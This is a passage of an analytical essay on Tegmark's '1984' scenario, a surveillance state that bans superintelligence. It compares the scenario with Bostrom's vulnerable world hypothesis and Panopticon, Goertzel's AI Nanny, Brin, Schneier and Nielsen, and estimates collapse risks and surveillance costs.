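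Earlier in the same chapter, Tegmark himself is skeptical about long-lived institutions. Discussing the people who would control an enslaved superintelligence, he writes that most organizations "fall apart after years or decades," and that humans have not yet achieved governance lasting many millennia. He credits only the Catholic Church with surviving for two millennia. He also warns that a system with too little "goal drift" may fail to adapt as technology changes. The 1984 state, whose rules nobody can change, has about as little goal drift as possible. Even if it stopped technology from changing, its climate, diseases and supplies of raw materials would still change.

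### Natural disasters and "permanently"

Natural disasters, which Tegmark expects to wipe out a low-tech humanity eventually, are very unlikely to do so within a few thousand years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of extinction from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the risk is about 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million.

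But a disaster could destroy the state without killing everyone. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the largest class of volcanic eruption happens about once every 17,000 years, though the true interval could easily be a third of that or nearly three times as long. At their central estimate, the chance of at least one in 10,000 years is about 44%. Years of failed harvests afterward might break a bureaucracy that depends on electricity, working cameras and food for its police. If every such eruption toppled the state, eruptions would account for most of the 0.007% maximum yearly risk, leaving about 0.001% for coups, revolts, epidemics and everything else.

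"Many millennia" is therefore very optimistic for a state of this kind, though not absurd. Lasting "permanently," Tegmark's other word for it, would require either that the risk of collapse keep shrinking toward zero or that people die out before anyone starts the research again. The first is hard to believe of a state that has given up AGI, and the second would not be a success for a policy meant to protect humanity. The ban could also fail while the state survives, since one decade of lax enforcement could be enough.

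### Guarding against an idea nobody remembers

Once superintelligence has been deleted from the records, the inspectors who have to recognize research that leads toward it may not know what it is. Tegmark doesn't discuss this problem.

Other people would probably think of superintelligence again. In 1863, before electronic computers existed, Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that machines would one day succeed humans as the dominant form of life. In 1965, when most computers still filled a room, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines. The 1984 state runs on machine learning, so its own engineers would have far more evidence to draw on than either man had.

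The state could keep a small office of people who know about superintelligence. Tegmark says only that the idea is gone from the *official* records, which allows for this. But these people would understand both the dangers and the potential rewards of superintelligence, and they would hold unusual power in a society where no one is supposed to. They would also have to pass their knowledge on for 300 generations.

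Alternatively, inspectors could enforce a simple rule, such as a limit on how many chips anyone may connect, without knowing the reason for it. But as algorithms improved, someone who knew the reason would have to keep tightening the rule, as with the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

The improvement would most likely come from the surveillance system itself. Beraja and colleagues also found that Chinese AI firms innovated more, in government and commercial products, after winning contracts of this kind. The 1984 state would have the same reason to want better software, because dissidents learn to evade the old version. An inspector who had never heard of superintelligence would have no reason to stop the police from improving the software.

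## How does the scenario compare with Bostrom's vulnerable world and other surveillance proposals?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), published two years after *Life 3.0*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful case for watching everyone. Bostrom, who then ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are technologies that do moderate harm or both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People haven't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they can't return a ball to the urn once they have drawn it.

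Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes." Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough. In that case, Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and sooner or later any inventive science student could have worked out how to make a bomb.

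According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition." This condition has three features. First, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, even when over 99% of people strongly oppose the act. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

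Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it's false.

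| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear standoff in which striking first is safe |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Much worse global warming |
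| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead by mistake | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

Close surveillance is mainly a remedy for Type 1 vulnerabilities. Types 2a and 2b mostly call for strong global governance, and Type 0 for more caution.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that people needn't draw from the urn blindly. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map would help anyone who wanted a narrow ban, including inspectors in the 1984 state who don't know what they are looking for. But publishing a good map of the most destructive possible inventions would itself be dangerous, for the same reason that Szilard couldn't explain himself to his colleagues.

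### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer," who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most rooms and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigator needs them, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional.

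Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. In 2019, with 7.7 billion people, this would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), but 0.8% at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. His claim was therefore true only by the second measure when he made it. Today, with 8.3 billion people and about $120 trillion of output at market rates, it is just about true by the first measure too.

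The $140 is an assumption, though, and Bostrom doesn't itemize it. Wages alone could use up most of it. Suppose the AI refers each of eight billion people to an officer once a year, for ten minutes. If officers work 1,800 hours a year, that takes about 740,000 of them. Weekly referrals would take about 38 million, not far short of the Stasi scaled up to the world's population. At $20,000 each, their pay would come to about $96 per person monitored. So the cost depends heavily on how often the AI mistakes harmless activity for a threat.

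The system would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, which is about 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city whatever the penalty. If police stopped 99.9% of those 8,000, eight would get through. With easy nukes, the world would lose eight cities, which would be horrific, but civilization would survive. If a single attack could ruin everyone, as with a sufficiently deadly engineered virus, police with the same success rate would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of stopping all 8,000. To have a 90% chance, they could miss no more than one in 76,000.

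Ćirković would rather reduce the number of people who want to do this. He thinks totalitarianism produces many of them, so surveillance could increase the danger it was meant to contain. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel isn't evidence of how common such people are.

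Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many members of this group it would take to cause a disaster. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range three orders wide and 5% of a range six orders wide. By the same logic, a surveillance state that doubled the residual would increase the risk only slightly. It would have to multiply the residual many times over to undo the benefit of effective policing.

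### Similar cameras, different purposes

The state in Tegmark's scenario uses surveillance to stop superintelligence research. Bostrom argues that ubiquitous surveillance and effective global governance together would stabilize the world against most vulnerabilities, so that research could safely continue.

| | The 1984 state | Bostrom's surveillance and global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To prevent superintelligence | To make continued technological development safe |
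| What is forbidden | Advanced AI research and, in practice, dissent | Acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and destructive uses of technology by states |
| Who rules | A leaderless world bureaucracy | States, under strong international institutions or one dominant power |
| Safeguards | None that Tegmark mentions | Blurring, redaction, supervision of officers, perhaps divided control |
| Duration | Many millennia, or permanently | As long as the vulnerability lasts, which could be forever |
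| The author's attitude | Never recommends it | Sees a considerable reason for it, gives no overall verdict |

Bostrom also considers relinquishment, but he rejects a complete halt to technological development. It would mean ending nearly all inventive activity in the world, which he thinks is unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favor limited curtailment, such as discouraging research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since cheaper enrichment would make nuclear bombs easier to build. A narrow ban on superintelligence could be another limit of this kind, and the Panopticon would be good at enforcing it because officers could see everything people type.

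Bostrom says his argument gives a reason to favor surveillance, but that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and other considerations could outweigh it. He warns that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government could also fall under a bad ideology and might then never allow anyone to try an alternative. This last possibility is very close to the state in Tegmark's 1984 scenario.

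Bostrom is less detached when he discusses timing. Someone might publish an easy recipe for mass destruction, leaving governments only hours or days to respond, which is too little time to build a surveillance system. One option is to build the system beforehand and leave it mostly unused. Tegmark's story starts when somebody switches such a system on. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests dividing control, so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more brutal one begun in a crisis. Both ideas are reasonable, but he gives no evidence that divided control would hold against a government determined to end it.

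Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of Type 1 devastation this century from 10% to 2%, but raise the chance of a permanent tyranny by two percentage points. It would then be four times as likely to prevent devastation as to cause a permanent tyranny. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters that the survivors could recover from, while a permanent tyranny rules out recovery. Anyone who thinks the tyranny would be more than four times as bad as the devastation therefore has reason to reject the system.

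A government that can prevent disasters also won't necessarily use its powers to do so. Officials afraid of losing their positions would have reasons to suppress harmless research that might help their opponents, and to develop dangerous weapons themselves. Bostrom says in a note that if AI police could crush any resistance and robots could replace workers, rulers would have less to lose by killing much of their own population, though they would often have less to gain as well. He also counts institutions and ideologies as technologies, so the surveillance state could be a black ball by his own definition.

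Peter Thiel, the investor who cofounded the data-analysis company Palantir, warns that fear of catastrophe would bring about a world state. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes him as saying that "one-world governance" is people's default answer to existential risks, and that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon nonstop. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel described the Antichrist as someone who aspires to world domination through a single state. The interviewer also read him a loosely quoted line from Bostrom's paper about the need for effective global governance. In a passage quoted in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025), Thiel says he wants people to discuss a "one-world totalitarian state" alongside other existential risks. That is a fair request, and Bostrom had listed such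 a regime as an existential risk in 2002.

Thiel has since applied the warning to ordinary politics. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that at closed-door talks in Nashville he called AI regulation a step toward a "one world government." That claim is exaggerated for a national licensing agency of the kind Tegmark wants, but less so for a treaty whose members would coerce countries that refused to join. Fortune (2026) observed that Thiel's Antichrist, a technocrat who speaks of safety and existential risk, closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel could still be right that fear leads people to accept more control. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and would probably welcome the Panopticon.

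### Which type is superintelligence?

Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, again in a note. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. This classification fits as long as only states and large firms can afford the necessary chips. In that case, the 1984 state's surveillance does little good, because it mostly watches people who aren't building superintelligence. It could even do harm, since, as Bostrom points out, the bloodiest wars between states depended on strong control at home, including conscription and propaganda. Governments would instead need an agreement with each other and some way to check a limited number of laboratories.

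It could also be Type 0. Every developer might cooperate, test carefully, go ahead, and still be wrong about safety. An agreement between states wouldn't prevent that unless it gave researchers enough time to find the mistake.

If better algorithms eventually let small groups build superintelligence on ordinary computers, something like the Panopticon would follow. But superintelligence that is this easy to build doesn't fit neatly into Type 1 either. Someone who sets off an easy nuke has to want the explosion, but someone who builds a superintelligence may only want to get rich or cure a disease, and wrongly believe they can control it. Such people could be much more common than one in a million. If there were 30 million capable programmers and one in a thousand thought it worth a try, police would have 30,000 people to stop, and at a 99.9% success rate they would miss 30. Harsh penalties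 would deter many of these people, since they have ordinary motives, so the state might need less surveillance than one would expect from these numbers.

The tag may also be poorly suited to detecting AI research. Cameras are good at spotting someone assembling a device, but dangerous code looks much like harmless code on a screen. To tell them apart, the monitoring software would need a good deal of the knowledge about building superintelligence that the 1984 state is trying to erase.

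### Is the 1984 state an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes a scenario in which a misguided world government halts technological progress. He noted that advanced surveillance could make such a government stable against rebellion. In 2013 he used the term "permanent stagnation" for outcomes in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the highest feasible levels of productivity and control over nature.

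Even a narrow ban can lead to permanent stagnation. If superintelligence is feasible and would make most of the difference, a society without it could improve its medicines and spacecraft forever and still fall far short of what is feasible. So banning only some AI research doesn't exempt Tegmark's state from Bostrom's objection to general relinquishment. The objection wouldn't apply if the ban ended once people knew how to build superintelligence safely, but nobody in the 1984 state is working on that.

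In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilization that survives but is stuck in a terrible form. He distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to leave, those that a small group imposes, and those that most people mistakenly want. The 1984 state belongs mainly in the first group because it has no leader and nobody can change its rules. It also fits the third slightly, since most of its people don't lament what they are missing.

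On each of these accounts, the answer depends on how long the state lasts. If it lasts until humanity dies out, it is an existential catastrophe. If it falls after 10,000 years and people then recover, it isn't, although more than a trillion people would have spent their whole lives under it, assuming a steady population of eight billion and lifespans of 75 years. A state without AGI would struggle to last even that long, so it is more likely to be an enormous but temporary disaster. It also has one advantage over extinction, because people can recover from it. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could consistently prefer the 1984 state while agreeing that it is horrific.

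### The bracelet and the nanny

The harshest surveillance device in *Life 3.0* is a "security bracelet" that appears outside the "1984" scenario. In chapter 4, Tegmark imagines that people in control of a superhuman AI make everyone wear one. It uploads the wearer's location, health and conversations, punishes offenses with shocks or drugs, and kills anyone who tries to remove it without permission. He brings the bracelet back in chapter 5 for the benevolent dictator, whose rule reminds Bloodworth (2018) of *Brave New World*. Bostrom's tag only captures video and sound, and people decide how to respond. Tegmark notes in chapter 4 that human police may refuse an order to kill some group of people, while an automated system would carry it out. The 1984 state has no superhuman AI to replace its police, so it would still depend on people who might hold back, as the security forces did in Leipzig.

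In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Ben Goertzel (2011), an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, proposes putting an AGI in charge for a limited time. It would be somewhat smarter than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. The AGI would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew of it. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Until then, people could work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted.

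Goertzel assumes that nobody can halt technology, and that destruction keeps getting easier while humans get worse at monitoring it. He also thinks a permanent or very long ban would be undesirable, which conflicts directly with the 1984 scenario. The abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), from the following year, does allow for a nanny that holds superintelligence back forever. Like the Gatekeeper, the nanny requires somebody to get a very powerful AI's goals right on the first attempt. Goertzel suggests the nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which most people would already call superintelligence. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making a fully friendly AI, so it would save little work if they are right.

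The time limit is the best part of the idea, and a human government could adopt it. A state with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year has about an 82% chance of lasting 200 years, but almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Officials would still have to give up power at the end, and by then they might have found reasons to keep it.

### Letting everyone watch

The science-fiction writer David Brin assumes that cameras will be everywhere and asks who gets to look through them. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. People in the 1984 state also keep one another in check, but they can only report one another for breaking the rules. Citizens of Brin's second city can use what they see to criticize the people in charge and replace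 them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that letting people watch each other doesn't remove differences in power. A citizen and a police officer may each have footage of the other, but only the officer can make an arrest. Openness also works badly against a black ball, because letting everyone look into every laboratory would spread knowledge of how to make it. Openness suits Type 2a better, where governments mainly need to know that their rivals aren't cheating. Even there, an inspector who can check a laboratory may also learn how to copy its work.

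The physicist Michael Nielsen hopes surveillance can be designed to avoid the choice between safety and freedom. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but is uneasy about Bostrom's answer and suspects there are others. Still, he asks whether people could build "provably beneficial surveillance," which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. By "provably" he means with very strong safeguards, including mathematical proofs where possible. He suggests it as an alternative to provably safe AI, an approach Tegmark has championed, because a safe design doesn't stop bad actors from building an unsafe one.

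Nielsen is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with the information they hold. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most of its targets. He also points out that designers of past surveillance systems rarely tried outside oversight, competition or dividing tasks among people with different motives, so there should be plenty of room for improvement. He is probably right about that, but the companies are a poor guide to a world state because they answer to courts and compete for customers, who can buy a different phone if they stop trusting Apple.
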